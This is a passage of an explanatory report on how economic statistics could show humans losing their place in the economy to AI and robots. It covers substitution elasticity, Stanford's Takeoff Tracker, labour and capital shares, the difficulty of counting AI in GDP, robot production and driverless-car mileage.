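*Y* = [*a* × *C*^*r* + (1 − *a*) × *L*^*r*]^(1/*r*), where *r* = (*s* − 1)/*s*

The number *a*, between 0 and 1, is the weight of compute in production. In a competitive market, companies buy each input until the last unit costs as much as it adds to output. Calculus gives these additions:

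price of compute = *a* × *C*^(*r* − 1) × *Y*^(1 − *r*)

wage = (1 − *a*) × *L*^(*r* − 1) × *Y*^(1 − *r*)

Multiplying the price by *C* gives compute's income, and multiplying the wage by *L* gives labour's income. When we divide one by the other, *Y* cancels out:

compute's income ÷ labour's income = *a*/(1 − *a*) × (*C*/*L*)^((*s* − 1)/*s*)

Suppose compute grows tenfold and the workforce stays the same. If *s* is 0.5, the exponent is −1, and the ratio falls to a tenth of its original value. If *s* is 2, the exponent is 0.5, and the ratio is multiplied by the square root of ten, or about 3.2.

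| Elasticity *s* | Price of compute relative to wages | Compute's income relative to labour's |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Falls to 1/100 | Falls to 1/10 |
| 1 | Falls to 1/10 | Unchanged |
| 2 | Falls to about 1/3 | Rises about 3.2 times |

In the first row, the law firm has ten times as many AI drafts but no more lawyers to check them, so extra drafts are worth almost nothing and nearly all the income goes to the lawyers. Someone who looked only at the spending ratio would conclude that machines were becoming less important, even though AI now does all the firm's writing.

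The ratio is no better as a guide to people's standard of living. Suppose compute starts with 10 percent of income and the amount of compute then grows tenfold. Its share of income falls to about 1 percent if *s* is 0.5 and rises to 26 percent if *s* is 2. In both cases, the formula gives a rise in wages of just over a fifth because workers have more computing power to work with, even though labour's share of income shrinks when *s* is 2.

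Wages can fall if AI learns to do new kinds of work, which the formula represents as an increase in *a*. If *a* went from 0.1 to 0.9 during the same tenfold growth, with *s* at 2, output would grow nearly ninefold and wages would drop by two-thirds. How *a* will change cannot be worked out from the formula or from a count of chips.

### Whether the work continues without people

The elasticity also affects people's bargaining power. With *s* at 1 or below, output in the formula is zero without labour, however much compute there is, so institutions would still have a strong reason to keep people willing to work. With *s* above 1, compute can produce some output by itself. If *s* is 2, *a* is 0.1, and compute starts level with labour in the formula's units, 1 percent of output would remain if all workers stopped. That share would rise to 7 percent after a tenfold increase in compute and 61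 percent after a thousandfold increase.

After the thousandfold increase in computing power, labour would still receive 22 percent of all income, and wages would have more than quadrupled. But a general strike would have lost much of its force. At the recent growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, that increase would take about seven and a half years, though the physical and financial limits on building chips make it doubtful that this rate will last.

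It would therefore help to know *s*. Bain found that the cost of tokens halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while their use grew 5.5-fold. If nothing else had changed, including wages and the number of workers, this would imply an *s* of about 2.5. But models also improved, more companies tried them, and agents began to use far more tokens on each task. These changes would have raised token use even at a constant price, so 2.5 is probably too high.

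Researchers can ask workers directly about replacement. In a 2026 survey of 1,106 employed US adults by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos, one in five said that AI now does work they used to hand to a colleague or contractor. These workers may well have gained control over their own jobs, since they no longer have to wait for somebody else. But the colleague or contractor has also become easier to do without, and the survey question doesn't distinguish between these changes.

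Interruptions to computing power or labour would provide better evidence, because they show whether a company can replace one with the other. A company that caps its AI budget, as Uber did, and then hires more people can still replace machines with human work. A company that keeps operating through a long strike by running more agents has shown that machines can replace the strikers' work. Researchers could record such cases even where the company's AI bill was a small fraction of its payroll.

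## Economic statistics: Stanford's Takeoff Tracker

National accounts measure nearly every paid activity in a country in money, which gives chips and workers a common unit. They record how much an economy produces and how the income divides between labour and capital. If machines took over most work, both should eventually change. In June 2026, researchers at Stanford University launched the Takeoff Tracker, which follows 12 indicators of such a change in the United States. *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), the launch note from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, defines takeoff as explosive economic growth driven by AI, in which capital replaces labour so well that adding capital alone can keep the economy growing.

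Rapid economic growth (takeoff) and people's loss of control over the economy (gradual disempowerment) could each happen without the other. They are connected because human work would no longer limit output after a takeoff, and institutions look after people partly because they need their work.

### Nordhaus's six signs

The Tracker builds on *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017; journal version 2021), by the Yale economist William Nordhaus. Nordhaus looked for signs that computing was about to make economic growth accelerate without limit. He set the threshold for a singularity at growth of 20 percent a year.

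In his model this happens if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above 1. Nordhaus simulated an economy with a fixed workforce, an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that becomes 10 percent more productive every year. Little seems unusual for decades, but growth explodes after about 70 years. By year 80 nearly all income goes to the owners of capital, yet workers are far richer in absolute terms, with wages growing by 200 percent a year.

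Nordhaus then tested the United States for six signs, mostly with data up to about 2015. The Tracker keeps half of them.

| Sign | What Nordhaus found | Does the Tracker use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Capital can easily replace labour | Ambiguous, with an elasticity of about 1 | No, because up-to-date and consistent estimates are hard to maintain |
| Productivity growth rises | No, it has slowed since the 1950s | Yes |
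| The capital share rises | Yes, by almost 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Yes |
| Capital grows faster and faster relative to output | No, the ratio was falling slowly | No, because a takeoff could move it either way |
| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | Yes | Yes |
| More and more productivity growth escapes the accounts | No | No, because nobody publishes regular estimates |

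The fourth sign is ambiguous because the ratio of capital to output can rise or fall depending on timing. Companies may build data centres for years before AI can do much with them, and capital then grows faster than output. Once AI can do whole jobs, each data centre produces more, and the ratio falls again. For the sixth sign, the Stanford researchers plan to use GDP-B, their lab's project for estimating what people gain from new and free goods that GDP misses.

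Nordhaus also extended the positive trends into the future. In his simulation, growth passes 20 percent a year when the capital share reaches about 80 percent. At the recent rate of increase, the United States would reach that share in about 2100, give or take 20 years. He called this kind of projection primitive, and the projected date would be far too late if the trend sped up, as his model predicts.

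### Twelve indicators and their readings

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) rated two of the Tracker's indicators as strong evidence of takeoff in June 2026, three as mild and seven as neutral. The 1 July update renamed it the Transformation Tracker and moved the real interest rate from neutral to mild. The researchers saw no decisive evidence of takeoff in either month.

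| Indicator | June 2026 | 1 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in output | Neutral | Neutral |
| Growth in total factor productivity (output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain) | Neutral | Neutral |
| Growth in output per hour worked | Neutral | Neutral |
| Ten-year interest rate after inflation | Neutral | Mild |
| Capital share of income | Strong | Strong |
| Network-adjusted capital share in electronics | Neutral | Neutral |
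| Highest network-adjusted capital share in any sector | Neutral | Neutral |
| Information-processing equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild | Mild |
| Software as a share of software and research and development (R&D) | Mild | Mild |
| Software and R&D as a share of business fixed assets | Strong | Strong |
| Growth in primary energy use | Neutral | Neutral |
| Growth in electricity generation | Mild | Mild |

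Five of the 12 come from the three signs that the researchers kept, and three of those five come from information capital. Interest rates are on the list because people who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer them more. Rates also rise when an extra machine earns its owner more. But government borrowing and central banks affect rates too, and the researchers describe them as elevated but not far outside their historical range.

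The makeup of the economy's capital is changing, but neither output nor productivity is growing unusually fast. A model by the economists Jones and Tonetti suggests why growth might lag. In it, work consists of many tasks that depend on one another, and the slowest ones hold back the rest. Even after machines have taken over most tasks, the few that people still do limit output, so growth accelerates slowly. If they are right, growth readings could stay neutral until late in a transfer of work to machines, though the people doing the remaining tasks would keep strong bargaining power until then.

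### How an old trend becomes strong evidence

The researchers use the same statistical test for all 12 indicators. They first convert each share *p* to its logit, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which has no upper or lower limit. On this scale, a rise from 95 to 99 percent is nearly as large as one from 40 to 80 percent.

1. They fit a straight line to each indicator's history up to 2019, usually starting in 1997. They also model how long its deviations from the line tend to last, because a year above the line often follows another.

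2. They simulate an artificial history with the same line and the same kind of deviations, then fit a new line to it. Many repetitions show how far the line could be off by chance.

3. For each repetition, they simulate the years after 2019. These paths centre on the level that the new line had in 2010, as if the trend had stopped in that year.

4. They compare the indicator's average over the past year with the simulated values. An indicator at or above the 95th percentile counts as strong evidence, and one between the 80th and the 95th as mild. At or below the 20th percentile it counts as contradictory evidence, and anything else is neutral.

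The third step has the largest effect on the results. In an invented example, the capital share starts at 35 percent in 2010 and rises by 0.3 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of about one point around that line. Leaving out the logit and the uncertainty about the line, 95 percent of the simulated values lie below 36.6 percent. If the share continues along its old line, it reaches 39.8 percent in 2026 and counts as strong evidence, though it passed 36.6 percent in 2015, seven years before the release of ChatGPT. If the simulated paths followed the old line instead, 39.8 percent would be their median and the reading would be neutral.

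This appears to be roughly what happened with both of the Tracker's strong readings. The researchers describe each as a continuing historical upward trend. Nordhaus had already found a rising capital share in data that ended in 2015, and particularly strong growth in intellectual property such as software and R&D. The test does not require a break from the earlier trend, though a reader who sees "strong evidence" next to the capital share might assume that one occurred after modern AI arrived.

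The researchers give two reasons for choosing 2010. The first concerns indicators that used to fall. Suppose a share stood at 30 percent in 2010 and fell half a point a year until 2019, when it levelled off at 25.5 percent. The old trend would have reached 22 percent by 2026, so the halt would count as strong evidence of takeoff in a test based on that trend. Compared with the 2010 level, 25.5 percent is still low and counts as contradictory. Second, the researchers want to treat a trend that persists as evidence in its own right.

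The second reason is easier to accept for a gradual transfer than for an explosion. If people lost their place in the economy over 50 years, the data might look just like a continuing trend, and a test only for breaks would miss the change. But an old trend is about as likely to continue without AI as with it, so its continuation is weak evidence of AI's effect. Publishing both versions of the test would help, because an indicator that had risen above its earlier trend would need a more recent explanation.

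Indicators can also reach mild or strong by chance. If nothing had changed since 2010, each would have a 20 percent chance of doing so, and on average two or three of the 12 would. In July, six had reached those levels. If the indicators were independent, six or more would do so by chance only about 2 percent of the time, but the indicators overlap heavily. For example, a software boom can raise the software share, the share of software and R&D in all assets, and the capital share together.

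### Following each dollar down the supply chain

A factory without workers would have a capital share of 100 percent, but it might buy all of its parts from companies with thousands of workers. The network-adjusted capital share corrects for this by measuring how much of each dollar spent on a product goes to owners of capital anywhere in the supply chain, including the factory's suppliers, their suppliers and so on. *Labor Intensity in an Interconnected Economy* (2014) derived a matching measure for labour.

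Two invented industries show how it works. Out of every dollar it receives, a server maker pays 10 cents in wages and 30 cents to its owners, and spends 60 cents on chips. A chipmaker pays 30 cents in wages and 50 cents to its owners, and spends 20 cents on servers for its own use. We can follow one dollar that a customer spends on a server:

| Step | Who receives money | Amount | To workers | To owners | Passed on |
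|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Server maker | 100¢ | 10¢ | 30¢ | 60¢ |
| 2 | Chipmaker | 60¢ | 18¢ | 30¢ | 12¢ |
| 3 | Server maker | 12¢ | 1.2¢ | 3.6¢ | 7.2¢ |
| 4 | Chipmaker | 7.2¢ | 2.2¢ | 3.6¢ | 1.4¢ |

After four steps, workers have received about 31 cents and owners 67, and just over a cent is still moving between the two companies. To include all later steps at once, let *S* and *C* be the network-adjusted capital shares of servers and chips:

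*S* = 0.30 + 0.60 × *C*

*C* = 0.50 + 0.20 × *S*

The solution is 68 percent for servers and 64 percent for chips. The server maker's ordinary capital share is higher, at 75 percent, because it is based only on the company's own 30 cents of capital income and 10 cents of wages.

If the server maker replaces all of its workers and its owners keep the 10 cents, its ordinary capital share rises to 100 percent. Its network-adjusted share rises only to 80 percent, because a fifth of the customer's dollar still reaches workers through the chipmaker. *S* can reach 100 percent only if the chipmaker also pays no wages. *How production networks amplify economic growth* (2018) follows dollars through a similar chain, in which an industry with no wage costs of its own still pays workers indirectly because its supplier spends everything on labour.

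The same reasoning applies with more industries. Any wage paid along the supply chain keeps the share below 100 percent, so a share of 100 percent means that production needs no paid human work at any stage. The Stanford researchers call this a full self-replication loop, the accounting counterpart of robots building robots. That description holds only if the calculation includes the machines themselves. National accounts normally treat long-lasting machines as investments rather than inputs, so a calculation that followed only inputs could reach 100 percent while people still built the machines by hand.

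This measure is arguably better than the ordinary capital share at tracking whether the economy needs people, and its current readings are much less dramatic. The network-adjusted share in electronics, the sector closest to AI hardware, is flat or falling slightly. The highest share in any sector is also flat, and is below its peak from earlier this century. Although the overall capital share is rising, electronics companies and their suppliers have not begun to do without workers.

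### What a falling labour share says about power

The labour share can fall for several reasons even when machines have not replaced any workers. The capital share that Nordhaus used is all income other than pay, so it includes mining royalties, interest and the earnings of self-employed people. For the whole economy, it also includes housing. Statisticians treat homeowners as landlords who rent their homes to themselves, so if rents double, a retired couple's recorded capital income doubles even though they still live in the same home. Nordhaus notes that some economists attribute much of the rise in capital's share to housing or to poor measurement.

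Accounting changes can also shift the measured labour share. SemiAnalysis' *AI Dark Output* notes that a 2013 revision added R&D and other intellectual property to investment in American GDP, which raised recorded output for the 1990s. Suppose an economy produces 100 and pays 60 of it in wages. If statisticians reclassify 3 units of research from a running cost to an investment, output becomes 103 and the labour share falls from 60 to 58 percent, even though no worker's job or pay has changed.

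Owners also spend some capital income on replacing worn-out equipment. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht 2026) identifies how fast equipment wears out as one of several questions that are often conflated in forecasts of the labour share. It matters for AI because chips last only a few years. If owners receive 40 out of 100 and spend 15 on replacements, they keep 25. If their share rises to 45 but they spend the extra 5 on replacement chips, they still keep 25.

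Researchers disagree about how much of the decline in labour's share of income comes from automation. *On the Welfare Implications of Automation* (2017) found that labour's share of American income fell from the 1950s on, while the share going to information and communication technology rose. Its model attributes about half of the decline to automation. *Capital Composition and the Declining Labor Share* objects that most estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour are around or below 1. If the elasticity is below 1, cheaper machines raise labour's share.

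The replacement of workers by machines might show up in employment before it shows up in income shares, but the 2026 evidence on young workers is mixed. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds has shrunk by 3.8 percent a year in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown by 2 percent a year in the least exposed. Other studies the lab cites link similar patterns to remote work or find no connection with whether a firm encourages AI use.

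Even if automation caused the whole decline, the income would go to the machines' owners. If every citizen held an equal stake in all companies, the labour share could fall to zero and income could still be divided more equally than it is now, but in practice ownership is concentrated. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, argues that full automation would remove a force that has kept saving alone from increasing inequality. In the past, as owners accumulated capital, each additional unit earned them less because it still needed workers. The essay adds that much of the wealth from AI was growing in private markets, which only large investors could enter. Its forecast is about which people benefit, and it could come true even if humans kept firm control of every machine.

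Income and influence can also diverge. Pensioners earn little from work, yet governments hesitate to cut their pensions because they vote. A group of workers with a small share of national income can have great leverage, as Britain's coal miners did in the winter of 1973–74.

The labour share is therefore a poor measure of bargaining power at any one moment, but a very large fall would still be hard to dismiss. If labour received 5 percent of income, few groups of workers could threaten to disrupt much of the economy by striking, governments would collect little from taxing wages, and most people would depend on what they owned or what the state chose to give them.

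### Four paths for wages

Whether the labour share collapses may depend on whether useful work has a maximum complexity. Nottingham's *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* discusses four scenarios by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. Korinek and Suh rank all tasks by complexity and assume that automation starts with the simplest tasks and advances to more complex ones.

In the first scenario, there is no limit to how complex tasks can be. Machines take over more and more tasks, but harder ones always remain for people, who keep a substantial share of income. In the second, the tasks people can do have a maximum complexity, because a human brain can do only a finite amount of computation. Once automation passes that maximum, people's share of income collapses. The one chart in *Gradual Disempowerment* is based on this scenario. The third scenario differs from the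 second only in speed. In the fourth, society reserves some jobs, such as those of priests and judges, for people even though machines could do them. This keeps labour scarce enough for wages to go on growing, but society gives up a growing amount of output.

Nottingham would like to believe in the endless line. Many people now do narrow versions of what was once a single occupation, such as scribe, so new work does seem to keep appearing. Nottingham quotes the counterargument that new jobs recombine old mental steps. Prompt engineering, for example, consists of deciding what one wants, writing a request, reading the answer and judging it. A machine that could already do each of those steps could do the job as soon as the job existed. Nottingham also came to accept the economist Phil Trammell's point that high wages are an incentive to automate. If people kept finding harder tasks, their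 pay would attract investment in machines to take over those tasks, and their share could fall even on an endless line.

A stable labour share today fits both the first and second scenarios, because in both, people still do the harder tasks until automation is nearly complete. In the fourth scenario, labour's share would stay high because the law required it, even though nobody needed the work. People would then depend on their ability to keep that law in force, which is a matter of political control that wage data cannot measure. Nottingham dislikes the idea because protected workers would collect high pay at everyone else's expense.

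### Why an AI share of GDP is hard to compile

The official accounts do not include the AI share of GDP that Kulveit and colleagues proposed. AI has no category of its own, as Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) notes, and spending on it is spread across cloud computing, software, professional services and dozens of other industries.

Much of AI's output is also hard to see in GDP because businesses use it to make other products. GDP counts only final goods and services, to avoid counting the same value twice. If a bank pays $1 million for AI services and sells $10 million of loan advice to households, GDP rises by $10 million, and no line in the accounts attributes $1 million of that to AI. Fortune (2025) reported a Goldman Sachs estimate that such accounting had left most of AI's contribution out of measured GDP, with revenue from AI infrastructure adding $160 billion to "true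 GDP" since 2022.

Investment is easier to see. Spending on data centres, computing hardware and networking reached 1.4 percent of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7 percent, according to Epoch AI. This spending adds less than its full amount to GDP, because GDP measures domestic production. Statisticians therefore subtract imports, and most of the hardware comes from abroad.

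The subtraction goes wrong for the most valuable part. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) follows a chip with round, hypothetical prices. Nvidia designs it in the United States and pays $10,000 to have it made in Taiwan. It sells the chip for $40,000 to a foreign server maker, which sells it on inside a server to an American data centre for $50,000. Nvidia has added $30,000 of value, but the accounts miss all of it:

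| Per chip | What the accounts should show | What they show |
|---|---|---|
| Spending by the US data centre | +$50,000 | +$50,000 |
| Exports (Nvidia's contribution) | +$30,000 | $0 |
| Imports | −$50,000 | −$50,000 |
| Added to US GDP | +$30,000 | $0 |

No export appears because customs forms record only goods that cross the border, and the chip never enters the United States. A separate payment to Nvidia for the design would have counted as an export of intellectual property, but nobody makes one. Apple mostly avoids the problem because it imports its phones at the manufacturer's price and adds its markup inside the country. Taiwan correctly leaves Nvidia's profit out of its own accounts, so that profit is missing from every country's GDP.

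Epoch AI estimates that this made American growth look about 0.3 percentage points too low over the past year. For comparison, the latest quarterly growth rate was 1.5 percent. If Nvidia's profits kept growing at their current pace, the gap could approach two points a year by the end of 2028. That could hide part of the acceleration the Takeoff Tracker is meant to detect, at least in readings that rely on GDP.

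The US Bureau of Economic Analysis told Epoch AI that data for such sales are not available from customs documents or other sources. International guidelines from 2025 call for counting them as American exports. An earlier version of the idea met political resistance from people who feared that counting goods made overseas as American would undermine efforts to bring factories home. The bureau took five years to carry out the last update to the guidelines. Adding up incomes instead of spending captures Nvidia's profit, but the resulting total has errors of its own, partly because people hide income from the tax authorities. This total was 0.9 percent below GDP in early 2026.

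Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, come closest to a direct estimate. They imagine that all of America's AI data centres and research labs sit on an island that trades with the human economy. The island imports electricity and human labour and exports AI services, and it also invests in new AI models. Its GDP is what it produces minus what it imports. For 2025 the calculation is:

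| Billions of dollars, 2025 | |
|---|---|
| AI services | +164 |
| Computing used to develop new models | +110 |
| Electricity | −12 |
| Human labour | −11 |
| AI GDP | 251 |

This is about 0.8 percent of American GDP, similar to the revenue of the country's airlines. The evidence for the components is thin. Korinek and McKelvey assume that companies split their computing equally between serving customers and research, that AI services sell for 1.5 times the cost of the computing, and that the staff who run them cost a tenth as much as the computing. They also treat chips as imports to the island. Nvidia earned around $120 billion before tax in the United States in the year to January 2026, so including chip design would increase the size of the AI economy by nearly half.

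An even bigger difficulty is that the price of AI at a fixed level of performance has been falling by about 94 percent a year, after adjusting for longer answers. From this, Korinek and McKelvey estimate that real AI GDP has grown by about 2,600 percent a year. Valued at 2023 prices, AI GDP in 2025 would be $31 trillion, more than the entire American economy produced in 2023. The AI share of GDP is therefore either under 1 percent or over 100 percent, depending on which year's prices are used. The second figure is absurd as a share, because nobody would have bought that much AI at 2023 prices. Korinek and McKelvey caution that better benchmark results may not translate into economic value, and estimate that these gains could have added at most four percentage points to American growth in 2025.

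For measuring control, the island's trade may be more useful than its size. At present the island sells most of its AI services to the human economy and has to import human labour to keep running. That labour costs $11 billion, about 4 percent of what the island produces. If that share fell towards zero while more of the island's output went into developing its own next models, the figures would begin to show an economy that worked mainly for itself. The current figures cannot show such a shift in output, because the equal split between customers and research is an assumption. AI companies know the real split and could publish it.

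## Robot numbers and the control of physical work

Physical work needs power and steering, and machines can take over one without the other. When a farmer ploughs with a tractor, the engine supplies nearly all the force and the farmer steers. In rich countries, engines took over most of the power long ago, but people kept steering. A measure of who controls physical work therefore has to track who or what does the steering. Many robots move with nobody at the controls, but the available statistics record how many robots exist, not who or what directs them.

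### How many robots there are

Factories had 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, 9 percent more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). The federation, an industry association, estimates the stock from sales data it collects from nearly all suppliers. Factories installed just over 600,000 robots during the year, but the stock grew by about 410,000, so roughly 190,000 old ones must have gone out of use. The federation expects 806,000 installations in 2029.

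Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, estimate the production of a wider range of robots:

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years |

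The total is about 50 million robots. Two-thirds are wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners, and 0.03 percent are humanoids. If humanoid production grew a hundredfold, the total would rise by about 3 percent, so tracking the machines most likely to replace manual workers requires separate figures for each type.

The number of humanoid robots is growing fastest, but this growth is the least informative because most of today's humanoids can do little useful work, and customers buy them mainly for research or marketing. Denain and Rivière put more trust in the trend for quadrupeds, which companies already use for inspection and security.

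### How fast output could grow

Denain and Rivière also ask what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work and demand became almost unlimited. They first look at earlier emergencies. American production of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it, so the yearly growth factor rose 2.2 times. In the most comparable cases, it rose 1.4 to 2.2 times. With a similar rise, the output of four-legged robots would double every five to eight months, and that of robot arms, drones and wheeled robots every 10 to 16 months.

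They then looked for physical limits on robot production. With unlimited funding, a new factory takes six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. Most parts are plentiful, but reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast spin into a strong, slow movement, are scarce. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and a humanoid needs six, so current production could supply at most 500,000 humanoids a year, even if every reducer went to them.

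If the surge in demand came at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and they consider 5 to 10 million plausible. The wartime precedents alone suggested 10 to 30 million, but the supply of reducers and factories would take time to catch up with demand.

These estimates assume that ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers run the whole expansion. The study therefore estimates how quickly people could build robots, and people could keep full control of the factories even if they produced millions of new humanoids.

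### Robots per worker

The best-known robot statistic is robot density, the number of industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees. The world average was 152 in 2025, or one robot for every 66 workers, according to Interempresas' *La densidad de robots es mayor en Corea del Sur*. South Korea leads with 1,066, about one for every nine workers. The United States has 323 and China 193.

Density has a denominator, which a plain count lacks, but the denominator can move it more than the robots do. The federation's last three annual releases give these figures:

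| Year of data | World density | China's rank |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 162 | 3rd |
| 2024 | 132 | 22nd |
| 2025 | 152 | 19th |

World robot density appeared to fall by almost a fifth in 2024, even though China installed 295,000 robots that year, more than all other countries together. The International Federation of Robotics' *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia and Americas* explains that China's ranking used updated workforce data from the country's statistics office. The new data counted many more workers, which lowered China's density. South Korea's density also fell between the last two releases, from 1,220 to 1,066, perhaps also because of a revision.

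Real changes in employment can also make robot density misleading. Suppose a country has 1,000 robots, all in car plants, and 50,000 factory workers, or 200 robots per 10,000 workers. If its clothing factories close and 10,000 people lose their jobs, density rises to 250, although nobody has bought a robot and the remaining workers do the same work as before.

### Who chooses the movement

Even an accurate count treats very different machines alike:

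| Machine | What or who chooses its movements | In the industrial robot count? |
|---|---|---|
| Tractor with a driver | The driver | No |
| Welding arm repeating a fixed path | An engineer, in advance | Yes |
| Drone with a remote pilot | The pilot | No |
| Sorting arm that finds objects by camera | Software, during the work | Yes |
| Driverless taxi | Software, during the trip | No |

The welding arm and the sorting arm each count as one robot. An engineer decided every movement of the welding arm in advance, so it has taken over less control than a driverless taxi, which is not counted. The federation counts professional service robots, such as those that move goods around warehouses, in a separate report. It counted almost 250,000 shipped in 2025.

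Denain and Rivière's wider count includes drones but has the same problem. Since the Russian invasion of Ukraine, production of small first-person-view drones has grown from improvised workshops to more than 2 million a year. A pilot typically steers such a drone by watching video from its camera, so adding millions of drones to the count can mean millions more machines controlled by humans.

A better measure would count work instead of machines, and only the part of the work in which software chooses the movements:

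machine steering share = work that software steers ÷ all powered work of the same kind

This measure leaves out the welding arm and gives a busy machine more weight than an idle one. The share would be hard to calculate for the whole economy, because an hour of vacuuming a living room matters less than an hour of moving molten steel. Hours are easier to compare within one sector.

### Driverless miles

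Road transport has good data on both parts of the fraction. Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, publishes the distance its cars have driven without a human driver, and the total had reached 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026. It was 170.7 million at the end of 2025, according to Chowdhry (2026), in *Waymo*. The US government's *Traffic Volume Trends* estimates that all vehicles together drove 1,643.6 billion miles in the first half of 2026. The share for that half-year is:

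(271.3 million − 170.7 million) ÷ 1,643.6 billion = 0.006 percent

That is about one mile in 16,000. It slightly understates the national share because it leaves out Waymo's competitors.

Driverless cars' share of American miles is growing. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) gives the total through September 2025, which implies that Waymo's cars drove about 44 million miles in the last quarter of that year, or 0.005 percent of the American total. From then to the first half of 2026, the quarterly distance grew by about 45 percent a year. At that rate, driverless cars would reach 1 percent of American miles in about 2040. This forecast is weak because it relies on three readings from one company, and a competitor's expansion could bring the date forward by years.

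Waymo's share of driving also depends on the total used for comparison. The national total includes lorries on rural motorways, while Waymo's miles all come from five metropolitan areas. Its share of taxi trips in San Francisco would be far higher, and more relevant to the bargaining power of the city's taxi drivers than its national share.

### The people who help driverless cars

Some driverless miles still involve human help, because a Waymo car can request advice from a remote worker when its software cannot resolve a situation. About 70 such workers were on duty at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars that drove over 4 million miles a week, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). About half of these workers are in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). A count of driving work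 inside the United States would miss that half.

Seventy remote workers on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week. If the cars average 20 miles an hour, their 4 million weekly miles take 200,000 hours. Even if every worker were helping a car every minute, they would be involved in about 6 percent of the driving time. Subtracting all of that time would leave the machines' share of national driving at about 0.006 percent.

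Waymo says its remote assistance workers advise its cars but do not drive them. In a letter described in Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, the company said its cars can reject the advice. Some staff could make a stopped car creep forward at 2 miles an hour, but the company said they had done this only in training. By this account, software does all the driving and people occasionally give it information.

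A stricter definition would count a trip as driverless only if nobody helped at all. Suppose a worker spends half a minute advising a car during a half-hour trip. Software steered for at least 98 percent of the time, but the trip wouldn't count. The stricter definition has some merit, because that half-minute may have been the only difficult part, such as getting past a fire engine. However, outsiders can't calculate how many trips meet it. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) sent 14 questions about remote staff to seven companies, including Waymo and Tesla, and all seven refused to say how often these workers step in.

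Other human work is not counted in the mileage under any definition. In *Cleaning Up Poop*, Reist (2026) interviewed a worker at a depot where people clean Waymo's cars. Without cleaners, the cars would soon lose their passengers, so cleaners have some of the leverage that drivers used to have.

### Would the share move if control moved?

The driverless share could also rise while people were gaining power. A blind passenger who can now travel alone has more control over her day. Taxi passengers never steered, and they still choose the destination. Waymo reports 82 percent fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, so pedestrians may gain as well. Drivers lose their work, and the company gains a say over how thousands of cars behave, but the driverless share doesn't measure whether a city can still overrule the company.

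A record of attempts to stop the cars would help separate these situations. In October 2023, California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, then Waymo's main competitor, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along the road, and Cruise took its cars off the streets. If a future regulator ordered the same suspension and found that the city could no longer move people or food without driverless vehicles, control would have shifted, even if the share of driverless miles had not changed for years.

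The steering share does better than a count of machine power when applied to past mechanisation. It would hardly have moved when tractors replaced horses, because a person directed both. If anything it would have fallen, since a horse can do some of its own steering. But it would have given a false alarm over lifts. Automatic controls took over nearly all the work of lift attendants during the twentieth century, and software or switches now steer almost every journey. Passengers lost no control in the change, because they still choose the floor.

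### Robots that make robots

Denain and Rivière mostly set aside the possibility that robots will build more robots. Robotic arms already help make other robots, and capable humanoids could also build factories, produce parts and generate data for training their successors. Denain and Rivière expect this to shorten their timelines, but only after people have built the first few waves of robots.

As long as making robots takes human work, the supply of workers limits production:

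robots per year = human hours available per year ÷ human hours per robot

The second number would show the feedback coming, provided that it includes every stage. Analysts already compare car factories by hours of labour per vehicle, but assembly is only a small part of the work. An invented example shows why the rest matters:

| Human hours per robot (invented) | People do every stage | Robots assemble | Robots also make parts |
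|---|---|---|---|
| Mining and refining | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Making parts | 50 | 50 | 5 |
| Assembly | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of building the factory | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Repairs over the robot's life | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 112 | 96 | 51 |

With 560,000 workers who each work 2,000 hours a year, the industry could make and maintain 10 million robots a year at first. Fully automating the assembly of robots would raise that limit only to 11.7 million, though it would attract press attention. Automating the production of parts as well would raise it to 22 million. If the total labor needed per robot fell to one hour, the same workers would be enough for over a billion robots a year, and ore, electricity and reducers would limit production instead. The network-adjusted capital share similarly traces wages along the supply chain, but hours have the advantage that a pay cut does not change them.

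Nobody appears to publish this total for any robot, but Denain and Rivière's staffing figures allow a rough estimate for the factory stage. The American company Agility plans to have 500 staff at its humanoid factory, RoboFab, and make 10,000 robots a year there, which comes to 100 hours of work per robot. Denain and Rivière suspect that 6,000 robots is more realistic, which would mean 167 hours each. They expect an industry making 10 million humanoids a year to need 40,000 to 120,000 factory staff, or 8 to 24 hours per robot. Making the parts could easily take more time than that. A humanoid contains 20 to 40 reducers, and if each took an hour of human work, the reducers alone would add 20 to 40 hours.

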